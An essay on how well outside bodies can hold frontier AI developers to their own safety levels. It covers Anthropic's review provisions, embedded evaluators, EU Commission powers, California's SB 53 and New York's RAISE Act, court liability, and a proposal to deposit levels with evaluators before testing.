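Anthropic designed most of the checks on itself. Its policy provides for an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. An outsider has to review a Risk Report only if the model is highly capable and the company has redacted the report significantly. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

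Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can see much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that they have begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Like a clinical trial's monitoring committee, they can see evidence hidden from the public. But the committee has a protocol that specifies when to recommend stopping. If an evaluator has no such protocol and reports that the risk seems high, the company can reply that it disagrees.

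The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict them or order their withdrawal, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, which a company might risk for a lead over its rivals, but losing access to the European market would be much worse. But the Commission does not approve each model before release, and under the Code of Practice developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can therefore punish a developer that ignores its own criteria more easily than one that sets lenient criteria and follows them.

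California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, shows the same weakness more clearly. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. These laws make it risky for a company to break its levels secretly, but they still allow it to lower those levels if it publishes the change.

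Laws of this kind may also discourage firm promises. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers will prefer goals to commitments. Mowshowitz asks whether this is why Anthropic describes the items on its Roadmap as goals. However, Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A legislature could remove much of the incentive to avoid firm promises by requiring every large developer to state a numerical minimum for certain safeguards, since a vague framework would then also be a violation.

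Courts may enforce levels indirectly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If a developer released a model that fell below the developer's own published minimum safety level, an injured person would have strong evidence of carelessness. But a court acts only after someone has been harmed, and the company might not have enough money to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

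Unlike a medicines regulator, none of these bodies applies a standard before the product reaches the public. Amodei has called for something close to this kind of regulation. In June, he wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

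A government can misuse a veto over releases. Mowshowitz distrusts companies' judgements of their own arguments, but concedes that officials could use arbitrary power as leverage against a company. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed how disruptive a decision without agreed criteria can be. Levels fixed in advance would constrain the regulator too, because a developer whose model met them could demand a reason for any refusal.

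Developers do not have to wait for such a law. Some have good reasons to keep a few levels secret, since an exact pass mark for a filter might help attackers. They could deposit the levels, the tests and the required confidence with an embedded evaluator before the final tests begin. After the release decision, the evaluator would publish a short statement of whether the model had met the levels and whether the company had changed any of them. This would be a small burden for the company unless it wanted to change the levels.
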